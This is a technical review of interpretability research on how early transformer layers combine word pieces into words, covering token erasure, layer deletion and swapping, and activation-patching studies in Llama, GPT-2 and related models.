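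| State at | Token decoded | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Fall | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | + |
| ary | g | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | + |
| ary | Cal | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | + |
| g | Cal | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | + |
| g | to | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | − |
| Cal | to | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | − |
| Cal | go | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | − |

The signed falls add up to 2.2, and dividing by 7 gives a score of 0.31. For the fragment "g", "ary", the two falls for "Cal" are subtracted, so the total is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the score is only 0.06. The whole word therefore scores higher than the fragment.

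To divide a document into units, the algorithm scores every possible sequence and repeatedly takes the highest-scoring one that doesn't overlap those already chosen. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, it picked out "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "low bass" (0.41). It also broke up some words. In the example output Feucht and colleagues published with their code, "itions" from "compositions" is a separate segment (−0.33).

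Across the 500 Wikipedia articles, the method listed 1,808 repeated sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. On Pile text the share was 29.7%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many words and names a random segmentation would produce. The Wikipedia list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words and 1.6% of the names in the articles, partly because a sequence had to occur at least twice to be included. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the Wikipedia sequences and 3% of the Pile sequences were words or names. Others were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model with a larger token vocabulary forms larger units, but the score may work less well for Llama-3-8b.

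High scores also depend on the tokens before the sequence. A three-token sequence has four positive terms, each at most 1, so erasure within it can raise its score to at most 4/7, or 0.57. Yet the top entry for Llama-2-7b on Pile text, the three-token sequence "lower case", scores 0.74. By the published formula, the rest must come from earlier tokens becoming easier to decode between layers 1 and 9. The same is true of nine of the ten highest-scoring Pile sequences. One possible reason is that attention had not finished copying the earlier context by layer 1. The score would then partly detect the start of a unit, where attention is still adding context to the state.

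### Loss or a change of code

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a token is gone. The drop in probe accuracy might mean that the probes saw too few names in training. Feucht and colleagues reject this explanation for two reasons. First, they argue that the probes should then also fail at the first and middle tokens of a subject, which they say does not happen. However, another passage in the paper's appendix describes a smaller drop at those tokens too. Second, subject and non-subject test sequences appeared in the probes' training data at similar rates, and the typical sequence of either kind did not appear there at all. The effect also remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that appeared often.

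These checks make uneven training data an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out that the model encodes the preceding token differently at the end of a word. Suppose the model represents "Star Wars" and "Star Trek" with two unrelated vectors. Each vector still determines that the preceding token was "Star", but the two share no direction that represents it. A linear probe would have to learn each name separately, and it couldn't learn a name missing from its training data. In an ordinary sequence such as "the table", a previous-token head can copy "the" in much the same way whatever word comes next, so the probe can handle combinations it has never seen. Names could therefore be harder to decode even if the probe saw both cases equally often in training.

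Word ends were probably common in the training data, since last tokens of multi-token words made up almost a third of the Wikipedia sample, although some of these were punctuation. But the probes have separate weights for each vocabulary item, and 428,000 training tokens provide, on average, only about 13 examples per item for Llama-2 and about three for Llama-3. If "Star" is encoded differently at word ends than in ordinary text, the probe has few examples from which to learn the word-end encoding. The probe that Rizwan and colleagues used for the current token has one map for all tokens, so this problem would affect it less.

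Feucht and colleagues used only linear probes trained on general text, and three further tests would help. Probes trained only on word ends could learn a code specific to those positions. Non-linear probes could find combinations of directions that linear probes miss. Testing on words the probe had seen in other sentences would show whether the state still identifies the whole word, which usually determines its pieces. Feucht and colleagues also studied only subjects familiar to the models, and suggest comparing them with invented names. If erasure results from storing a familiar name as a unit, it should be weaker for invented ones.

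Later work suggests that token information is re-encoded rather than completely lost. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) split words into single characters and still recovered many of the original whole-word tokens from the hidden states, even though those tokens never appeared in the input. Its scores at the best layer ranged from 51.1 to 96.8 across models and datasets. Rizwan and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy for current tokens at middle layers as a temporary re-encoding, although they did not examine word ends separately.

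Feucht and colleagues tested only two Llama models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 16 models for the letters in words and cites erasure as an established result, but it does not replicate that result because it did not separate single-token from multi-token words.

### Neighbouring tokens in BERT

Brunner and colleagues had already looked for neighbouring tokens in BERT's hidden states in 2019. They used the same kind of decoder as for the current token, but trained it to map a state to the input vector one, two or three positions to the left or right. The decoder identified neighbours much less often than the token at the same position. Accuracy fell with distance and depth, and differed between left and right neighbours.

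BERT processes the whole text at once, so attention at each position can copy information from tokens on both sides. Its training does not force it to treat left and right differently, but Brunner and colleagues take the result to mean that it does.

As with the current token, position information could have helped the decoder. A map that learned to shift a state's own position by one could select the right neighbour without identifying which token it was. The experiment therefore does not cleanly measure how much information a state contains about the neighbouring token itself. A probe that scores the whole vocabulary, like those of Feucht and colleagues, avoids this problem.

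Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how strongly each input vector affects a hidden state. The closest neighbours had more influence than distant tokens in the first, middle and last layers, which suggests that neighbours remain influential even where they are hard to decode. Voita and colleagues also found that neighbours affect the distances between states, and that the size of this effect changes with depth.

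### From nearby tokens to the whole prompt

Linear probes can sometimes recover words much further back than three tokens. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes on the last-layer state at a sentence's final full stop and recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Each probe predicts the word in one grammatical role, wherever it stands, from among the words that fill that role in the training sentences. This is easier than predicting which token in the entire vocabulary is exactly three places back, so the result does not conflict with low accuracy at short offsets.

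*Rep2Text* (2025) tried to reconstruct whole texts from the state at the last position in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, about where linear probes fail at word ends. It trained an adapter that passes this state to a second copy of the model, which then writes out the text. Word overlap with the original (ROUGE-1) was about 0.60 for 8-token inputs and 0.36 for 64-token inputs. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.30 for both 128 and 256 tokens. The reconstructions preserved the topic much better than the wording. The overlap did not fall when the length doubled from 128 to 256 tokens, which suggests that the decoder achieved much of the overlap at these lengths by guessing common words and words typical of the topic.

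At word ends, a language model used as a decoder has an advantage over a linear probe because it can turn a representation of "Star Wars" back into both words. But like other trained inverters, it can also guess words from context.

By the injectivity theorem, the same single state determines every token of the prompt, but the theorem does not require the states after "Star" to share a direction for that token. Erasure at "Wars" does not hinder SipIt's search for "Star", because SipIt uses the states at every position, including the one at "Star". Later layers can also attend to that state, so information about a preceding token that has become hard to decode at the end of a name can still reach later positions from that token's own position.

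## Deleting and swapping layers

Token erasure happens in the early layers, which suggests that these layers treat the input differently from later ones. Removing an early layer can show how much the rest of the model depends on this processing, which probes cannot measure. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted or moved single layers in trained models, without retraining, and measured how the predictions changed.

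They did this for every layer of four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 to 32 layers), testing on a million tokens from The Pile. If a model runs its layers in the order 1-2-3-4-5, deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5, and swapping layers 3 and 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5. They compared the changed model with the original by measuring the KL divergence between their output distributions and how often both gave the same token the highest probability.

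The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions when a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. The output probabilities then spread over very many tokens instead of concentrating on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swapping two did less than deleting one. Scores on the HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

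*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports a related test on GPT-2 Medium, which copies one layer's weights into another layer's place. Copying weights between layers 4 and 5, counting from zero, changed the output by a mean KL divergence of at most 0.036 nats. Of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, 22 stayed below 0.10, while the pair 0–1 reached 2.60. Garcia also states that every pair involving the last layer exceeded 2.0. This contradicts the count, because the last two layers are among the 22 pairs below 0.10, and it fits poorly with how well GPT-2 tolerated the swap of its last two layers.

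### Why middle layers tolerate changes

Let h be the state that enters two consecutive layers, and let f and g be the functions that compute what each layer adds. The three arrangements give

normal: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

first layer of the pair deleted: h + g(h)

swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

Suppose the state is a single number, layer f always adds 1, and layer g adds a tenth of its input. Starting from 10, applying f and then g gives 12.1, swapping them gives 12, and deleting f gives 11. After a swap, both layers still add to the state, and only their inputs change.

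For small updates, the errors are approximately

deletion: f + J_g f

swap: J_g f − J_f g

where J_f and J_g, the Jacobians, describe how each layer's output responds to a small change in its input. If neither layer depends much on what the other adds, the swap error is close to zero, but deletion still loses f. Garcia uses a similar argument to explain why exchanging two layers never changed the output more than replacing one with the other.

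Without a residual connection, g's only input would be f's output, so deleting f would give g an input unlike any it had received in training. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work on image networks in which only the models with residual connections kept working after layers were deleted. Lad and colleagues add that several parts of a model may contribute to the same prediction, so the others can partly make up for a missing one.

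A missing update can be large, however. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped one layer at a time, except the first and last, in six training runs of Pythia-160M. At the end of training, the missing update was on average 59% as large as the state, and skipping a layer changed the top prediction at 37% of positions. In OLMo-2 7B, a larger and deeper model, skipping a layer changed only 13% of top predictions, although on different text.

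The residual connection compensates less for a missing first layer than for a missing middle layer. If a middle layer is deleted, the next one still receives the outputs of all the earlier layers, so its input is fairly similar to what it received in training, whereas if the first layer is deleted, the second receives only the input embedding. Swapping the first two layers causes the same problem for the second layer, and the first layer then receives a state that the second has already changed.

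The current token is still easy to recover after the first layer is deleted, because the raw embedding identifies it. The predictions fail anyway, so the cause cannot be missing information about the current token. The later layers depend on something the first layer adds or on the form it converts the token into.

### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine the deletion results with other measurements, some of them on Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and propose that causal language models work in four stages. Early layers join neighbouring tokens into representations of words and names (detokenization). Layers up to about the middle build more abstract features (feature engineering). The next layers turn these features into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling), and the last few remove what is no longer useful (residual sharpening). The boundaries are approximate,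 and one layer may take part in several stages.

To study feature engineering, they trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed below about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The logit lens gave very uncertain predictions in these layers, and they interpret this as a sign that the model has features it has not yet turned into a prediction. Some of the uncertainty may come from the lens itself, since Belrose and colleagues showed that it decodes earlier layers inaccurately.

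The evidence for prediction ensembling comes from MLP neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens. Lad and colleagues found these prediction neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and looking for a few large positive values. These neurons first appeared around the midpoint of the models and then became more common. The logit lens's predictions also started to approach the final output at about this depth.

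Near the end of the model, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumbered prediction neurons, and the MLPs wrote their largest outputs. To test whether the late layers sharpen the prediction, Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of a model made its output more certain. This fits the proposal, but greater certainty doesn't by itself show that the layers removed obsolete information. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls this stage residual calibration and presents the scheme as a hypothesis instead of a framework.

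Lad and colleagues also found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar states. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. But states in a residual stream resemble one another even if the layers do unrelated work, because each layer adds its update to the sum of the earlier ones. For example, if a state is the sum of ten perpendicular updates of equal length, adding an eleventh produces a state whose cosine similarity to the previous one is 0.95.

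Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, quantify this with a CKA-based estimate of how many distinct states a model passes through. If the updates from a model's L layers are unrelated, the estimate is only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.94 for 32 layers. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested scored even lower, mostly because their updates were correlated. They warn that a low score does not show that a model leaves its layers unused. For the same reason, similar states within a block are weak evidence that its layers perform one shared step.

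### Evidence for detokenization

If early layers join neighbouring tokens, their attention heads should attend mostly to nearby positions. Lad and colleagues measured the average attention weight on tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places back in GPT-2, Phi and Pythia models. Early layers put much more weight on the nearer tokens, and this difference shrank with depth.

Detokenization would produce this preference, but so would a previous-token head, whether or not the two tokens belonged together. The fall with depth is also ambiguous because attention weights sum to one. If deeper heads put more weight on the first position of a text, for example, less would remain for nearby tokens.

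In a second test, Lad and colleagues looked for heads that respond to the word itself. They built 16-token sequences whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate", and compared them with sequences that did not end in such a word. In the four-token words, head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attended from the last token most strongly to the first, and less to those in between. It did not do this in the comparison sequences. A simple preference for nearby tokens would put the most weight on the closest token, so this head seems to respond to word structure.

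The result shows where the head attends, but not what content it copies or whether later layers need that content. Activation patching experiments on word formation, which replace states inside the model, test this more directly.

### Whether first-layer fragility is evidence for detokenization

Lad and colleagues list extreme sensitivity to deletion as a sign of the detokenization stage. But they also describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token, and say that tokens are joined only after it. If so, the damage from deleting the first layer cannot be evidence that the layer joins tokens.

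The description of the first layer is too strict, because its attention heads can read the embeddings at other positions. It may be roughly right if the heads contribute little. Deleting the whole layer can't show whether they do, because that removes the attention and the MLP together.

The first layer is also important in networks that have no split words to rejoin. Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer of a transformer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only very slightly. They note that earlier researchers had found the first layer exceptionally important in residual image networks too. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a related pattern in protein models, which usually have one token per amino acid. Skipping early-to-middle layers affected later computation most, and skipping many of the late ones changed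 little. Protein models may still combine neighbouring tokens, but they do not need to rejoin words that a tokenizer has split.

Large activations at the first position may also explain why deleting certain early layers harms the model. Gahtan and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B, the norm of the state at this position peaks at layer 2, where it is 310 times the norm at other positions. This state is largely independent of the text when every input begins with the same BOS token. If later heads direct surplus attention to this position, deleting a layer that helps create the state would disturb attention throughout the text. In Gemma 3 12B, the norm peaks at layer 7, at only 11 times the norm at other positions, so this explanation predicts that deleting a later layer would do the harm in that model.

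Deleting a layer can also change the length of the state. The next sublayer normalises its input, so this length doesn't affect its output. But that output is added to the unnormalised state, and the shorter the state is, the more the addition can change its direction. Suppose the first layer normally raises the state's length from 1 to 10, and a later layer adds an update of length 5. The update is normally half as long as the state, but if the first layer is deleted, it is five times as long and largely determines the new direction.

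The state may also point in a direction that did not occur in training. In that case, later layers could fail even if a short period of retraining would let them work without the first layer. Different changes to the model would distinguish between these explanations.

| Change to the model | Cause supported if most of the damage disappears |
|---|---|
| Replace the first layer's output with its average over many tokens | Loss of a fixed component |
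| Delete the layer everywhere except at the first position | Loss of the large activation there |
| Delete the layer and rescale the embedding to the usual length | Change in the state's length |
| Compute the layer's output for each token on its own | Loss of processing of the current token |
| Delete the layer and briefly retrain the others | Unfamiliar input to later layers |

The fourth change is the most direct test of detokenization because it keeps everything the first layer does to a single token and removes only the information from neighbouring tokens. If the model still predicted well, joining tokens could not be the main reason it needs its first layer. Results after retraining are harder to interpret because another layer could learn to join tokens. Comparing the damage at single-token and multi-token words would also help, since it should be greater at multi-token words if the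 detokenization hypothesis is right.

Lad and colleagues did not separate these causes. They replaced each deleted layer's output with zero rather than its average so that the deletion results would be comparable with the swaps. Tao and colleagues separated the size of the missing update from the sensitivity of later layers by rescaling the updates from two training checkpoints to the same relative size. As Pythia-160M trained, the average effect of deletion, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure related to KL), rose from 0.072 to 0.122. With the updates rescaled, the effect fell slightly, from 0.0290 to 0.0264. The growing damage therefore came from larger missing updates rather than more sensitive later layers. The direction of the update also mattered. Their study left out the first layer, but the same method could be applied to it.

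Another control removes a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) uses such a test to distinguish direct effects from those that pass through the layers in between. Applied to the first layer, the test would show whether many later layers use that layer's output directly or whether the damage from deleting it begins in the second layer and spreads.

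### Newer models and exceptions

Newer causal models also have fragile early layers, but the fragile point is not always the first layer. Garcia's replacement test on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, gave no finite KL divergence for three pairs of neighbouring layers: 0–1, 5–6 and 6–7. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) also found a boundary at layer 6 in a 36-layer model. Skipping or repeating a block with layers from both sides of this boundary made accuracy collapse.

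A large activation that appears at one particular layer would produce such a sharp boundary several layers into a model, while detokenization would not obviously do so. Gemma's peak at layer 7 shows that a large activation can arise at about this depth. However, neither replacement nor block-skipping tests this explanation, and the layers near the boundary could also carry out some other essential step.

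The results for late layers vary more. In the 36-layer model, skipping layers beyond layer 25 had little effect on accuracy, but Lad and colleagues found that several models were sensitive to changes in their final layers. The measures differ, and a model can still choose the right answer after its output probabilities have changed considerably.

The choice of layers to delete also depends on the test. Removing the one layer that Garcia selected by CKA raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the one selected by exchanging neighbouring layers raised it by 2.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, selecting layers by replacement or by exchange worked about equally well.

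A model's ranking of layers by sensitivity stays fairly stable during training. Tao and colleagues compared five checkpoints in each of several OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Pythia models. The median rank correlation was 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. Individual layers still changed considerably, most often in the first third of the layers they tested. In OLMo-2 7B, the early layers they tested became less sensitive during training.

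The clearest exceptions come from models that do not simply predict the next token. In ESM3, a protein model trained to restore masked tokens, skipping the earliest layers had the weakest effects. The training objective alone probably does not explain this, because the other protein models followed the usual trend even though their objectives differed.

Goel and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which layers to skip in the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B, and most of the chosen layers were in the first 40–60% of the model. With eight layers skipped, no two of them adjacent, the model kept 94% of its original accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. It kept only 40% when the algorithm could choose adjacent layers. LLaDA also receives words split into pieces, so it must be able to process split words without some of its early layers, although a remaining adjacent layer may perform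 part of a skipped layer's function.

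## How early layers join word pieces into words

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". In a causal model, the state at "Libert" cannot depend on "arian", so the state at "arian" is the first that can represent the whole word. It starts as the same embedding that "arian" would have at the end of "vegetarian". An attention head can add a vector computed from "Libert", which makes the state a sum of two pieces, and an MLP can then respond to their combination. Let x be 1 if the state contains "Libert" and y be 1 if it contains "arian", and let each be 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) is active only when both pieces are present, and its output weights can then write a vector for the whole word.

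Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, described neurons that seem to work this way and called the process de-tokenization. Their models used an activation function designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. One early neuron responded to "ing" when it followed "Trend". They also found neurons near the output that did the reverse. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. Elhage and colleagues called these observations very preliminary.

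### Finding the whole word at its last piece

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words in the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They split words that are normally a single token into two to five pieces, then compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the input embedding matrix. At layer 15, the closest row belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases. When a typo had caused the split, the closest row belonged to the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases.

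Words that always take several tokens have no row of their own. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote all the pieces correctly for 64% of the words. For 22.6% of the words, it failed whichever layer the state came from.

In layers 1 and 2, the second piece of a word attended strongly to the first, more than a single-token word attended to the token before it. This attention then fell by up to 90%, and in most of the middle layers it was lower than for single-token words. This is what one would expect if the last piece takes in information from the earlier pieces in the early layers.

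To test the MLPs, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP outputs at "ing" that resembled the embedding of "eating", and set them to zero. The share of words they could read from the state fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. Part of this drop is expected, because the method removes vectors that resemble the word and then checks whether the state still resembles it. A test on capital cities avoids this problem. With country names split in two, the model gave the right capital in 88% of cases. This fell to 74% when they removed random MLP outputs and to 41% when they removed those that resembled the country's name.

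### Activation patching with paired words

Activation patching can locate the components that join word pieces into words. Researchers run a model on two inputs. They then repeat one run, but replace a single component's output with its output from the other run and let the later layers compute as usual. If the result moves towards that of the other input, the component's output carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

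Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, applied this to 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B. They split the words artificially so that they could use the model's own state for the unsplit word as a reference. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity at layer 30 of 32 between the state at the last piece and the state of the unsplit word. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most probable next token matched that of the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. "Advanced" split as "ad" and "vanced" led to continuations such as "technology". Split as "advance" and "d", it led to "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

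They then paired successful and failed splits that share one piece.

| Shared piece | Successful split (canonicity) | Failed split (canonicity) | Source of the difference at the last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | Information that attention brings from the first piece |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | The last piece itself and how the model processes it |

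After copying a component's output from the successful run into the failed one, they measured how close the patched state came to the reference for the successful word, here "poor" or "folder". If c is this similarity, the share of the gap that the patch closes is

(c_patched − c_failed) / (c_successful − c_failed)

When they patched the attention output of layer 1 in pairs with the same last piece, the average similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.44 for the failed run and 0.91 for the successful run. The patch therefore closed 53% of the gap (0.25 of 0.47). The 0.44 is also a baseline for the canonicity scores, because it is the typical similarity to a different word's reference. At 0.48, "err" + "or" is hardly closer to "error" than a different word typically is.

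### Two steps in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B

Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. In pairs with the same last piece, patching layer 1's attention output had a larger effect than patching any other single component. Patching components in layer 0 had no effect, although attention there could already have read the first piece. But deleting layer 0's MLP output at the last piece did about as much damage as deleting layer 1's, which lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Both layer 0 results fit Lad and colleagues' description of the first layer as an extension of the embedding that mainly processes the current token.

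The attention patch also raised the share of runs in which the most probable next token matched that of the unsplit successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. The successful splits themselves matched in 60.4% of runs. A patch from an unrelated word raised the share only to 3.9%. For ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

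When two words shared a first piece, their layer 1 attention outputs were nearly identical, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, and swapping them closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last. However, some of the MLP output's effect may come just from identifying the last piece, since in a patched run on "fo" + "od" the copied output is the only source of information about "lder". Copying the MLP output from another word that ends in "lder" would show how much of the effect depends on the combination.

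Three attention heads together accounted for 39 of the 53 percentage points in the attention result. The vectors they wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016, so the alignment is real but weak, and the heads' output is not a complete representation of the word.

Kaplan and colleagues described the MLPs as retrieving words from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter dispute this because canonicity rose smoothly when they scaled the layer 1 MLP output from zero to its normal strength. But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector, adding half of that vector would have moved the state part of the way. Scaling the attention signal before it enters the MLP would be a better test of the lookup account.

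### Longer words and other models

Words with more pieces need more layers to join them. In Llama-2-7B, patching the whole state at the last piece closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. These tests used pairs that differ only in the first piece, and the positions between the first and last pieces help pass its information on. Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at these positions in a successful run with states from the failed run, although the tokens there were the same. Canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and these layers came about one layer later with each step along the word.

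Both steps appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight model families, but their depth varied with how the model receives position information. The table gives the layer, counted from zero, at which patching the state first closed 80% of the gap. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
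| Rotary | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B, GPT-J-6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo-1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the ranges as 1 to 5 layers for rotary models and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B are the closest comparison because they share training text, tokenizer and activation function. GPT-J reached the threshold at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. GPT-J is larger, but size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the much smaller Pythia-410M reached the threshold at layer 3.

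The proposed reason is that rotary encoding lets a head select the previous position directly, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which position is one step back. Busigin and Pinter have not tested this. Training the same architecture with each encoding would test this explanation and rule out other differences between the models as the cause.

### What the early-layer probe predicts

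Busigin and Pinter also trained a linear probe to predict from an early state whether a split word would succeed. The probe only separates splits in the top fifth for canonicity from those in the bottom fifth, leaving out the middle 60%, and does not identify the word or its pieces. They report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful split scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

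At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the probe scored 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. A probe trained on isolated words still scored 0.91 on unseen words in sentences. Including the middle 60% would make the task harder.

The probe may partly rely on which piece comes last. In the printed examples, several of the worst splits end in a single letter, such as "show" + "n" and "media" + "n". No word had splits in both the training and test data, but different words can end in the same piece. However, accuracy rose over the first layers, which suggests that the last piece's embedding alone is not enough.

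### Word pieces in the attention weights of GPT-2

Attention has to find the right pieces before it can bring them together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 does this, using its weights alone. With e for the token embedding, p for the position vector and σ for the standard deviation used in layer normalisation, the score before the softmax that position i gives to an earlier position j is

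s = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ / σⱼ

where the matrix W and the vector b come from the head's query and key weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms.

| Term, without σ | Depends on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| eᵢWeⱼ | Both tokens | In some heads, favours tokens that belong together |
| pᵢWpⱼ | Both positions | Varies in waves and favours nearby positions |
| b·pⱼ | Earlier position | Rises almost steadily with j, which favours recent positions |
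| b·eⱼ | Earlier token | Tends to favour rare tokens |
| pᵢWeⱼ and eᵢWpⱼ | One token and one position | Small |

The token–token term links the pieces of a word. GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and in head 4, "Liber" had the highest value for "tarian" of all 50,257 tokens. In head 7, the two highest values for "iens" belonged to "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". To test this more widely, Kamoda and colleagues checked whether the term was higher for pairs of tokens that often occur together in web text. Head 7 had the highest AUROC, at 0.88. Head 1 scored only 0.40 because its values are higher for copies of the current token.

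The two position terms together strongly favour nearby tokens. At position 500 in real text, head 7's attention largely followed this pattern, whereas head 1 attended mainly to position 500 itself because its token–token term was so large. A head such as head 7 can therefore find a nearby token that is a likely partner.

Frequent pairs also include names such as "Michael Jackson", so the result applies to common sequences in general, not only to split words. The attention scores also don't show what a head copies. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of Busigin and Pinter's gap. If the smallest GPT-2 is similar, its first layer can pick out the right pieces well before the model has joined them. A preference for nearby tokens is already present in the first layer, which also complicates the proposed reason why such models join pieces more slowly.

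### Recovering ordinary tokens from single characters

Input split into single characters is a harder test because the model must also find the word boundaries. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* compared the states at each layer with the input embeddings and counted an ordinary token as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. Gemma-2-9B recovered most tokens in its early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest only in its middle to late layers. The table compares each model's best layer with its accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy.

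| Model | Tokens recovered | Accuracy with ordinary tokens | Accuracy with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the amount recovered at the best layer does not explain how much accuracy a model keeps. The timing of recovery seems to matter more. The study removed each ordinary token's direction from the states at its characters, starting at a chosen layer and continuing to the end of the model. Starting early reduced accuracy substantially in all three models. In Llama, most tokens were recoverable after the late rise in recovery, but starting the removal then had little effect, probably because the model had already used the words.

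The intervention did not always remove the direction used to detect the word. The study detected words with the input embeddings but removed directions taken from the output matrix, and these matrices differ in Qwen2.5-7B.

A second experiment stopped characters of the same ordinary token from attending to one another in the first five layers. Recovery fell in every model and dataset. When attention was blocked only within "France" in a question about the country's capital, the probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and Rome, Berlin and Madrid became plausible answers. The model kept the information that the question asked for a capital but largely lost which country it named. As printed, the mask also stops each character from attending to itself, so it may block slightly more than the exchange between characters.

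### Whether the pieces have to be erased

These experiments show how the model forms the word, but not that it has to remove the pieces to do so. Deleting the MLP outputs that resemble the word usually prevents it from appearing, so the model adds the word as new content rather than uncovering it by removing the pieces.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that layers add the word's representation until it "takes over" the hidden state. This could happen through dilution alone, without the layers removing information about the pieces. In Busigin and Pinter's most successful splits, the final cosine similarity to the unsplit word averaged 0.97. At that similarity, the part of the state perpendicular to the unsplit word's representation has about 24% of the state's length, since √(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.24. That part could contain traces of the pieces, though nobody has shown that it does.

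Token erasure makes the pieces hard for linear probes to read by around layer 10, but Llama-2-7B can often write out all of them from a single inserted state. This writing test worked best at layer 7, so the two results do not describe exactly the same states. Both are consistent with the model re-encoding the pieces as a single vector for the word.

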